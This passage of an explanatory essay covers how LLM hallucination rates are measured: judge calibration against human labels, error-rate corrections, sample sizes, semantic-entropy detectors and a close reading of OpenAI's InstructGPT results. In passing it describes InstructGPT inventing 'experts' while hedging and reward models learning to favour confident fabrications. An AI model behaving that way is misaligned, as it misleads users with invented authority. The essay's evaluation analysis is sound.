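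Anthropic's published results are shares of questions, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's shares of claims. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists 70.2% correct on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. The model also had the lowest rate of wrong answers, 12.1%, on a test in 12 languages with questions from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite also uses prepared questions rather than samples of conversations.

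Outsiders can run tests that use prepared questions. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis test models from many developers on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, and Fan and colleagues have published their benchmark. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra come from its own tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the prompts and the grader. Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, but OpenAI could still let an independent evaluator grade a sample of the answers. Until that happens, these figures are reasonable evidence that OpenAI's newer models make fewer errors than its older ones on the same prompts, but much weaker evidence of how often any one model is wrong.

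## Checking the scorer and the size of the sample

HalluHard, FACTS Grounding, Vectara's leaderboard and OpenAI's system cards all depend on automatic judges, because people can't read thousands of answers every time a developer releases a model. The judges' mistakes affect the published hallucination rate, and so does chance, since a different sample of questions would give a slightly different result. An evaluator can measure both effects and partly correct for the judges' mistakes, but only with some human labels.

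### Comparing the judge with people

The evaluator draws a random sample of answers from the models under test, and at least two people independently label each one as hallucinated or sound. The evaluator first checks how often these people agree, because nobody can show that a scorer is more accurate than the labels used to test it. If they often disagree, the labelling rules are probably unclear on some point, such as how much rounding is acceptable in a figure, and the evaluator should settle it before testing the scorer.

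Percentage agreement is misleading when hallucinations are rare. If people mark 10% of answers as hallucinated, a judge that never flags anything agrees with them 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the observed agreement *p* for the agreement *e* that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

For the judge that flags nothing, *p* and *e* are both 0.90, so kappa is 0. Two people who each flag 10% of answers would agree by chance on 82% of all answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

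Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) did this in *MISHAP-Bench* for models that answer questions about audio clips. Seven graduate researchers labelled 1,000 responses. The judge agreed with the human labels on 90.1% of responses, with a kappa of 0.80, while people agreed with one another on about 94%. Giving the judge a separate rubric for each question, describing what counted as hallucinated or grounded, improved agreement more than any other change. Web search added almost nothing.

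The 90.1% is probably a little optimistic, because Soi and colleagues revised the rubrics and the judge's prompt by studying where the judge disagreed with people on the same labelled responses. They also took the prompt's six worked examples from those responses. It is safer to set aside some labelled answers that nobody looks at while adjusting the judge.

Judges also differ greatly on the same task. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models to write his biography and listed the false statements they made. He then gave five judge models the list and asked which statements on it appeared in each biography. On a scale that combines precision and recall, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.93. Yet GPT-4o-mini's biography of him had no errors and Gemini 3 Pro's had four, so a model's accuracy as a writer is a poor guide to its accuracy as a judge. Even Gemini 3 Pro missed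 one in eight of the listed errors, and a judge working from a list cannot catch errors that are not on it.

### Correcting the observed rate

A single agreement figure doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. Some papers reverse the terms. For example, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

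Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and a model gives 1,500 answers, of which 100 are hallucinated.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 70 | 1,330 | 1,400 |
| Total | 150 | 1,350 | 1,500 |

The judge flags 10% of answers as hallucinated, but the true rate is 6.7%. Nearly half of its flags are false alarms, because it has many more sound answers than hallucinated ones to misjudge.

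An evaluator sees only the bottom row and has to work backwards. The observed rate is made up of the hallucinations the judge catches and the sound answers it wrongly flags:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The corrected rate here is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 / 0.75, which is 6.7%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

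This judge would be right on average about a model with a true hallucination rate of 20%, but it overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. It would report 5% for a model that never hallucinated. It also shrinks differences between models, so a fall in the true rate from 40% to 10% would look like a fall from 35% to 12.5%.

#### What the correction costs in human labels

Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates from a limited number of labels. If people had labelled 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers to obtain the figures above, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use would give the 6.7% a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way. Most of that comes from uncertainty about specificity, so labelling about 160 sound answers and 40 hallucinated ones instead would narrow it to about 5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling ten of each first and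 using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

It may be better not to use the judge at all. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and counted the hallucinations, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points. They also wouldn't need to collect hallucinated answers to measure the judge's sensitivity. At this rate, finding each one means reading about 15 random answers. Taking them from answers the judge had already flagged would make the judge seem to catch everything.

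Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise than the same number of human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is most useful when the true rate is near 50%, but current models often have hallucination rates well below that. A company with a fairly good model and a budget for a few hundred labels should probably have people read a random sample of the model's answers, and use a judge mainly to find errors or watch for sudden changes.

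### When the correction fails

The formula doesn't work if the judge is no better than guessing, because the denominator is then zero or negative. It can also give an impossible estimate. If the judge in the example flagged only 3% of answers, the estimated true rate would be −2.7%. A negative estimate can come from sampling error or from the judge having higher specificity on these answers than on the labelled ones.

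A more serious problem is that the judge may err differently on a new model. Suppose the new model's hallucinations are subtler and the judge catches only half of them. If the true hallucination rate is 10%, the judge flags 9.5% of answers. An evaluator who still assumes a sensitivity of 0.80 will estimate the rate at 6%. The new model will seem slightly better than the old one, which was at 6.7%, when it is much worse. An automatic judge also overstated InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA.

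Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows what an evaluator would have concluded about Gemma's lead, in percentage points, using each of two judges.

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
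|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, same error rates assumed for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, error rates measured for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Correcting with shared error rates moved the estimate, which was already wrong, further from the true value, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded that value. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Gemma, Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, and random guessing gives 1. The correction divides by this sum minus 1, so a sum close to 1 magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful.

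A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust them, giving the verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. It put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 5. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and weakening the claim when those rates are high or differ a lot.

His mathematics questions show that passing this check isn't enough. The two models were practically tied, and the judges' error rates did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 5.7 or 8.9 points and made the gap look reliable.

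Even careful researchers sometimes apply error rates to cases where they have not measured them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a classifier to label 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. The study measured the classifier's sensitivity on 70 pairs and its specificity on 94, none of which paired two human reviewers, but applied the resulting correction to human pairs as well. The paper calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". Hallucination rates should come with a similar warning more often.

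### How many answers a claim needs

Even with a perfect judge, the measured rate has sampling error. For an observed rate *r* on *n* independent answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). A rate of 5% on 1,000 answers therefore has a margin of about 1.4 points. If a second model scores 4% on a separate 1,000 answers, the margin on the difference is 1.8 points, so we can't tell from this test which model is better. Narrowing that margin to one point would take about 3,300 answers from each model. Giving both models the same questions can help, because neither benefits from an easier set.

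That formula fails when the evaluator finds no errors, since it gives a margin of zero. The evaluator can instead calculate how high the true error rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of finding no errors. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 answers in a row without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no errors in 300 answers therefore supports only the claim that the true rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

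| Answers checked, no errors found | Highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

For more than about 30 answers, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers.

The first row applies to Monperrus's benchmark. He collected only one answer from each model, which gives very little evidence about any model's hallucination rate. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none, and those differences could easily be luck. Thirteen models wrote a biography of him without a false statement, but that is too little data to support his conclusion that "zero-hallucination is achievable". The benchmark is still a good test of judges, because Monperrus knows the truth about his own life.

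The answers also have to be independent. In HalluHard, some invented references reappeared in later turns of the same conversation. If 300 answers come from 100 conversations, and the three answers in each tend to be right or wrong together, the sample gives closer to the information of 100 independent answers, and finding no errors supports an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate. Several claims from the same answer have the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles this by resampling whole papers when calculating its confidence intervals.

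The table assumes that whoever checks the answers misses nothing. If a judge catches 80% of hallucinations and people review everything it flags, finding no real hallucination in 300 answers supports an upper limit of 1.25% on the hallucination rate. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% is harder still, because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would wrongly flag about 150 of 3,000 sound answers, and people would have to review them all.

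### How much the scorer can change the result

Soi and colleagues checked the scorers of two existing audio benchmarks against human judgement. For each benchmark, they took 1,000 responses from eight models, applied the original scorer, and had people label the same responses. Both scorers gave far higher hallucination rates than the human labels did. The scorers mostly compared a response with a correct option, so a model that admitted uncertainty, corrected a misleading question or gave an incomplete but supported answer could count as hallucinating. The groundedness judge from *MISHAP-Bench* gave hallucination rates close to the human ones on both benchmarks.

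People and the judge both found considerably more hallucination on *MISHAP-Bench* itself, whose 12,000 questions Soi and colleagues designed to provoke it. One question asks how many times a cat meows in a recording that contains only a doorbell. Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest hallucination rates of ten models, 36.1% and 36.5%, and Soi and colleagues concluded that no model they evaluated was reliably grounded. This is fair for these ten models on these questions, but we can't assume the same rates for ordinary requests or for models working from text.

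The judge is also given a description written for the original dataset instead of the audio, so it may fail a response that mentions a real sound the description leaves out.

Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. In one of their illustrations, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence and on how it compares the markings. A scoring rule can also give a high score to an almost useless detector. Under a rule that accepts any marking inside a passage that a human marked, marking a single character in each hallucinated passage earned a perfect score, although it covered only about 3% of the hallucinated text.

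The source of a benchmark's hallucinations also matters. RAGTruth collects errors that models made while doing normal tasks. PsiloQA withholds the text a model needs to answer, which makes the model more likely to invent something. Other benchmarks insert false statements into correct text. A detector may learn to recognise signs of the insertion and then do badly on natural errors. A company choosing a detector should therefore test it on labelled answers from its own application, because a high benchmark score may not predict how well the detector will catch the errors that occur there.

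### Wrong keys, leaked questions and related judges

Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, about the share that Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA. If a model has 300 answers marked wrong, correcting the references would change its 30% error rate by at most 3 points. If a model has 40 marked wrong, up to 30 of those may be right, so its true error rate could be as low as 1% instead of 4%. Evaluators should therefore reread the questions that the best models fail. They should also check a sample of the answers marked correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer as the reference, perhaps because it learned from the same faulty source.

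Leaked questions instead raise a model's score, because the model can answer them from memory. Monperrus chose himself as a subject partly because there is little public information about him. But his paper lists the false statements about him with corrections, including where and when he earned his doctorate, so later models may learn the answers from it. Keeping some questions private, as Artificial Analysis and Google DeepMind do, reduces this risk.

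A judge might also favour models from its own developer. The judge in *MISHAP-Bench* was a Qwen model, and so was the model with the lowest hallucination rate. Its 0.4-point lead over Gemini is too small to trust when the judge disagrees with people on one response in ten. But another Qwen model, Qwen3-Omni, had a rate of 63.6%, so the judge did not simply favour the whole family. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 underrated Gemma 3, a model from the same family, and Mistral Large made nearly the same mistake. These cases are too few to show whether favouritism is common. An evaluator can test for it by using the same human labels to compare a judge's specificity on answers from its own family with its specificity on answers from other models.

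### Detectors that need no reference answer

Once a model is in use, there is often no reference answer or source document to check against, so some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model itself. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, samples several more answers to the same question and compares each sentence of the main answer with them. If the main answer says a company was founded in 1987 but the others say 1991 and 1979, the date is suspect.

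Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a statistical measure. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model checks whether each answer implies the other. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" belong together, but "in the 1930s" does not, because it doesn't imply 1932.
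3. Calculate the share *p* of answers in each group, and from these the entropy, −Σ p ln p.
4. Flag the question if the entropy is above a threshold, which the evaluator sets using labelled examples.

If all ten answers to a question mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six give 1932, three give 1930 and one gives 1923, it is 0.90. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30, the maximum. Grouping answers by meaning matters because otherwise a model that phrased one fact in ten ways would also get the maximum entropy.

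For longer answers, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the measure to each claim. The model answers the prompt 25 times, and a second model labels each new answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. The entropy of those labels is the claim's score, so a claim contradicted by all 25 answers would score 0, the same as one they all supported.

Semantic entropy can be measured without retraining the model, and it detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual words. But generating many answers to every question takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reached the same accuracy with 41% fewer answers on average. Other researchers have trained probes to estimate the entropy from a model's internal activity.

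Results on other tests have been less impressive. *BEACON* (2026) reports a score of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for a detector that combines it with 30 other signals. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. The new detector's developers ran the comparison on their own benchmark, which may favor their method, but 0.60 is low enough to justify testing semantic entropy before relying on it.

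#### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues tried to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that a model gives arbitrarily and that change from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it may give the same false answer every time, in which case its semantic entropy will be zero. Huang points out that a model's agreement with itself is not independent evidence. Disagreement can also mislead, because a model asked to name a novel by Dickens might give ten different correct titles.

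*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but at least as many consistent ones. All four types of detector in the study struggled with consistent errors. Suppose a small model makes 60 inconsistent and 40 consistent errors on a test, and a larger one makes 10 inconsistent and 40 consistent errors. A detector that catches every inconsistent error and no consistent ones would find 60% of the small model's errors but only 20% of the larger model's. A user who relied on it would miss 40 errors with either model, even though the larger one makes half as many in total.

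The same study found that the errors a model makes consistently often differ from another model's. Adding evidence from a second model's internal activity improved detection in three model families. This requires access to the second model's internals, and it won't help when both models have learned the same false statement. Catching these shared errors requires evidence from outside the models, such as a reliable document or a person who knows the answer.

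## Reading a reported gain: InstructGPT against GPT-3

In early 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3. Both models are too old for their scores to be useful in judging a 2026 chatbot. But OpenAI published a lot of detail about the comparison, and its claims changed from one document to the next, so this is a good case for learning how to read a reported improvement.

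### How OpenAI trained the models

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, and about one in nine came from customers.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which gives any answer a score. If *a* is its score for the answer the contractor preferred and *b* its score for the other answer in the pair, training reduces the quantity

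−log σ(a − b),

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. It depends only on which answer the contractor preferred, not on the reason. If contractors tended to prefer a confident answer with an invented date to a vaguer one, the reward model would learn to prefer it too.

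Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts to train the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This made the model worse at several standard language tests, so they mixed in more training on the web text GPT-3 was originally trained on. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the models trained with this mixture, which have 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

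During training, the contractors treated helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, but in the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. InstructGPT therefore improved on truthfulness even though its training ranked helpfulness higher, which makes the result more convincing than a gain in helpfulness would have been. Because of that ranking, the reward model may also have learned not to penalize some inventions in answers that seemed helpful.

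### From 41% to 21%

To evaluate the models, contractors rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and gave it a series of yes/no labels, including one for hallucination. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that on closed-domain prompts, the contractors marked 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's as containing hallucination.

The rate fell by 20 percentage points, or about half. OpenAI gave both rates, so readers can work out what the change meant in practice. Out of 100 summaries, about 20 fewer would have contained invented content, but about 21 still would have.

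Both figures are averages that OpenAI took over model sizes, so neither is the rate of a single model. If the three InstructGPT models had rates of 30%, 20% and 13%, from smallest to largest, the average would be 21%, but a customer who chose the smallest model would get a rate of 30%. An appendix charts the results for each size.

#### How much of the use it covered

Summarisation (4.2%), answering questions about a supplied text (2.6%) and extracting information from one (1.9%) together made up only 8.7% of the customer prompts that OpenAI sorted by type. Nearly half asked the model to generate something, such as a story or an advertisement. OpenAI's closed-domain label, which applied to 11.8% of the 3,196 test prompts, was a little broader than these three types, perhaps because rewriting a supplied text can also count.

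So the comparison rests on about 377 prompts. If contractors labelled one answer from each model per prompt, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, so chance can't explain a 20-point fall. The test set also averaged fewer than two prompts per customer, so a few heavy users with unusual requests could not have produced the result. But the fall applies to only 11.8% of prompts, so it lowers the share of all outputs with a counted hallucination by only 2.4 points.

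The quality of the hallucination labels is harder to judge because OpenAI published no agreement figure for them. When contractors compared answers for overall quality, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons. Random mistakes would probably have hidden some of the gain, while mistakes that favoured fluent, well-organised answers would have exaggerated it.

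#### What the models did differently

Some of OpenAI's published samples suggest what changed. One prompt gave a newspaper passage about unemployment and asked for one positive and one negative trend, as bullet points. GPT-3 instead continued the article, adding statistics about long-term unemployment and a quotation from an economist, none of which was in the passage. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points, but the first suggested that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months when, according to the passage, the pace of gains had slowed.

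Both answers are ungrounded, but GPT-3 didn't attempt the task, while InstructGPT attempted it and got the source wrong. Part of the 20-point fall may therefore come from InstructGPT doing what the prompt asked instead of continuing the text. Following the prompt benefits customers, but it is weaker evidence that the model had become better at checking its statements against a document. OpenAI also labelled whether each output attempted the correct task, so it could have reported hallucination among only the outputs that did.

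InstructGPT also added plausible details. When asked to turn a recipe into a shopping list, it specified eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef, although the recipe gave neither quantity. Even a contractor's example answer for the unemployment passage contained an inaccuracy, giving an earlier weekly total of benefit claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000. Whether that answer would fail or be accepted as rounding depends on how strict the grader is. OpenAI chose these samples to illustrate a range of tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how common each error was.

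A fair comparison also has to prompt the older model well. GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, and it did considerably better when the prompt opened with a few worked examples. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such opening. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 was given the opening. The 41% hallucination rate is for plain GPT-3.

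#### Reading comprehension did not improve

SQuAD v2 and DROP are also closed-domain tests, since each question comes with a passage that contains the evidence. Their scores measure how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer. These are OpenAI's results for the largest models:

| | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, no examples in the prompt | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2, with examples | 69.8 | 69.9 |
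| DROP, no examples in the prompt | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 33.3 |

Without examples, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on both SQuAD v2 and DROP. With examples of the expected answers, the gap disappeared on SQuAD v2 and nearly disappeared on DROP. Much of the gap therefore probably came from the form of InstructGPT's answers, since even a correct full sentence matches a two-word reference poorly. OpenAI had evidence that InstructGPT invented less than GPT-3 on customers' prompts, but not that it answered more questions correctly from a passage.

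### A TruthfulQA gain that shrank

OpenAI's second measure was TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions. OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022 in the post *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which included a chart showing scores of 41.3% for InstructGPT and 22.4% for GPT-3. An early version of the paper, released at about the same time, used the benchmark's own automatic judge.

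Evans, Lin and Hilton, who had created TruthfulQA, published an analysis of several new models on the Alignment Forum in 2022. They graded a random subset of InstructGPT's answers by hand and got lower scores than the early version of the paper had reported. The automatic judge had matched human grades well on earlier models, but InstructGPT's style was different, with long answers full of qualifications. In the judge's training examples, qualifications had usually accompanied true answers, so they may have made the judge more likely to grade an answer as true. The judge may also have graded an answer as informative because it mentioned concrete facts, even if the answer never asserted them.

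InstructGPT often wrote that it was difficult to say whether something was true because it depended on several factors. Evans and colleagues explain that, under the benchmark's rules, this answer is false if those factors don't make the question hard to settle.

OpenAI's own example of this style came from outside TruthfulQA. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced a mock dialogue about enlightenment and smelly feet. InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, that "some experts believe" eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and that no hard scientific evidence supported any such theories. The tone is cautious, but the experts are invented and the answer never rejects the premise. For a similar case, OpenAI told its contractors that a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should refute the premise, not reply that the matter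 isn't totally clear.

OpenAI suspected two causes. Few of its training prompts contained false premises. It had also told contractors to reward humility about what is known, which may have taught the reward model to favour hedging in general. A grader could make the same mistake by rewarding hedging whether or not it is warranted.

#### Two versions of the paper

OpenAI then had people grade the TruthfulQA answers. It thanked Evans and Lin in the paper's acknowledgements for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains, but it did not revise every passage to reflect this. OpenAI submitted the preprint of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* on 4 March 2022, and NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published another version later that year.

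| | Introduction | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3 | "Small but significant" improvements |
| NeurIPS version | Truthful and informative answers "more often" than GPT-3 | "Small but significant" improvements |

The doubling claimed in the preprint's introduction is hard to describe as a small improvement. The scores in the January chart have a ratio of 1.8, so the claim was probably left over from the draft that relied on the automatic judge. The NeurIPS version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is worded more carefully and is the one to cite. Both versions show the human grades only in a chart, without percentages, so a reader can't easily tell how small the improvement was. Evans and colleagues described OpenAI's gains from fine-tuning as large, although that judgement also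 covered WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web.

The average also hides a decline at the smallest size, 1.3 billion parameters, where human graders scored InstructGPT slightly below GPT-3. The automatic scores still in the preprint's appendix show an improvement instead. With the standard prompt, the judge rated 19.3% of GPT-3's answers at this size truthful and informative, compared with 28.5% of InstructGPT's. The judge therefore reversed the result for the small model, which an evaluator would have missed by assuming that it only added a few points to every InstructGPT score.

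#### How much the prompt mattered

The same appendix gives scores for three prompts. The standard one contains six example questions with answers. An alternative asks the model to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. The third combines that instruction with the six examples. These are the automatic scores for the largest models, as shares of answers that the judge marked both truthful and informative:

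| Prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six examples | 25.1% | 68.9% | 43.8 points |
| Instruction | 22.6% | 49.4% | 26.8 points |
| Instruction and six examples | 24.2% | 31.5% | 7.3 points |

The judge inflated InstructGPT's scores, so none of these differences is a good estimate of the true gain. The models, questions and judge are the same in every row, but the reported gain ranges from 7 to 44 points depending on the prompt. A developer could publish only the first row and claim that the score nearly tripled, even though every published number would match the results.

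The "no comment" instruction lowered InstructGPT's scores partly because it invited the model to abstain. With the combined prompt, the judge marked 61.0% of InstructGPT's answers truthful, about half of them uninformative. GPT-3 was truthful on 43.8%. OpenAI concluded that the InstructGPT models, when given this instruction, tended to be truthful and uninformative instead of confidently stating something false, and that GPT-3 was less good at this. That would be an improvement for a user who could look up the answer elsewhere, even though the combined score barely shows it. But abstention can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction should have raised InstructGPT's truthfulness score, which instead fell from 71.2% with the six examples alone to 61.0% with the combined prompt.

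OpenAI also checked whether the choice of questions favoured InstructGPT. The benchmark's creators had filtered about half of the questions against GPT-3, so almost any other model might look better on those. On the remaining questions, InstructGPT's lead was only a couple of percentage points smaller and still statistically significant, so the filtering explains little of the gain.

### Supervised fine-tuning alone hallucinated less

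OpenAI compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT in its headline figures, but it had also tested a model that went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and no reinforcement learning. The chart in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* covered all three, with results combined across model sizes. A copy of the post on a personal website preserves the values:

| | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
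|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, trained only to imitate contractors' answers, made up information less than half as often as InstructGPT. Yet people preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest SFT model in 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning may have made hallucination worse but improved the answers enough in other ways that people liked them better. If so, a developer can raise human preference scores and the hallucination rate at the same time.

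The chart doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the increase, because reinforcement learning started from a different model than the SFT model in the chart. The researchers trained the SFT model in the chart on the contractors' answers for 16 passes. They trained the starting model for two passes, with 10% of GPT-3's pretraining data mixed in. The chart doesn't include the starting model's hallucination rate. Reinforcement learning more than tripled that rate if it was 5%, but reduced it if it was 25%.

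OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on more web text during reinforcement learning, to protect its scores on standard tests. It warned that this might make some undesirable behaviours more likely if the web text contained them. The increase could come from the web text, the preference scores or both.

Answer length is another possible explanation. The contractors' answers to their own prompts made up nearly nine tenths of the fine-tuning data and had a median length of only 18 tokens, so the SFT model probably learned to be brief. Evans and colleagues found that InstructGPT almost always wrote long answers to TruthfulQA questions. Longer answers are more likely to fail when a single error fails the whole answer. To take invented numbers, if each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with four claims would fail 7.8% of the time and one with nine claims 16.6%. Those failure rates are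 very close to the ones in the chart. If length were the whole explanation, InstructGPT would have been as reliable per claim as the SFT model and would have told the user more.

TruthfulQA gives some evidence that the SFT model avoided errors by saying little. Its score in the chart is slightly below GPT-3's. In the appendix, with the standard prompt, the judge marked 51.5% of the largest SFT model's answers truthful but only 27.1% both truthful and informative. Nearly half of its truthful answers gave little or no information. However, TruthfulQA has no source documents, and a model that gives uninformative answers about popular myths might still summarise a document in full.

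To settle the question, OpenAI would have had to label outputs from the starting model on the same closed-domain prompts, count claims as well as whole outputs, and run reinforcement learning with and without the web text. The chart supports a narrower claim, that this SFT model invented something in fewer closed-domain outputs than InstructGPT did, by about nine percentage points. A company that wanted only short summaries in 2022, and could accept some missing detail, might reasonably have preferred it. There are plausible reasons why either kind of fine-tuning can add errors, but we can't tell from this chart which of them applied.

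#### The 17% and the 21%

InstructGPT's hallucination rate is 17.2% in the post and 21% in both versions of the paper. GPT-3's rate is 41% in all three. The fall from GPT-3 to InstructGPT is therefore 58% by the post's figures and 49% by the paper's.

Neither the post nor the paper explains why their figures differ. OpenAI may have collected more labels between January and March, or the post may have used a different variant of the model, but these are guesses. The paper is the better source for the headline rate because it describes the method more fully. The 7.8% for SFT comes from the post, so the safest comparison is with the post's 17.2%, not the paper's 21%. The SFT model hallucinated less than InstructGPT by either figure.

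### Questions to ask about a reported gain

The fall in hallucination on closed-domain prompts is large enough to be credible despite most of these doubts, but human grading did not confirm the doubling on TruthfulQA. A reader could have distinguished the stronger claim from the weaker one by asking the following questions, which apply equally to a system card published this month.

- What did the graders count as an error, and did they check answers against a source or against the facts?
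- What were both rates, and what was the denominator?
- Did both models get the same prompts, tools and time to reason, and did the older one get a prompt that suited it? OpenAI's test prompts came from customers who were using an early InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI repeated the preference comparison on prompts written for GPT-3 and found little change. A similar check for hallucination would have been useful.
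- How many independent prompts does the result rest on, and what share of real use do they represent?
- Who graded the answers? If a model did, has anyone compared its grades with human ones on the new model's answers?
- Did the answers become longer, shorter or vaguer, and did the model decline more often?
- Does the average hide a model size, subject or type of prompt that got worse?
- What else changed between the two models? A claim that one training step caused the gain needs a comparison with the model just before that step.
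- Do the introduction and the results section describe the gain in the same way, and is there a later version of the document?
- Is the tested model the one that customers can use? The InstructGPT models that OpenAI put on sale in January 2022 were updated versions, trained by a slightly different method from the ones in the paper, so even the 21% was never a measurement of the product.

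## Why errors remain after training, retrieval and reasoning

InstructGPT still made things up after its training, and so do the much better models of 2026. Part of the problem begins in pretraining, before any training for helpfulness. Each later step removes some errors and can add others.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model (one that has had only pretraining) would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They connect writing with classifying sentences as valid or invalid, and researchers have studied for decades why programs make classification errors. Writing only valid sentences is in a sense harder than classifying them, because the model has to tell them apart from all the plausible false ones.

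The argument runs as follows:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors.
2. Set a test in which half the items come from the error-free training distribution and half are errors picked at random.
3. Turn the language model into a classifier. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise.
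4. Compare *c*, the share of test items the classifier gets wrong, with *err*, the share of the model's own output that is false.

Kalai and colleagues prove that

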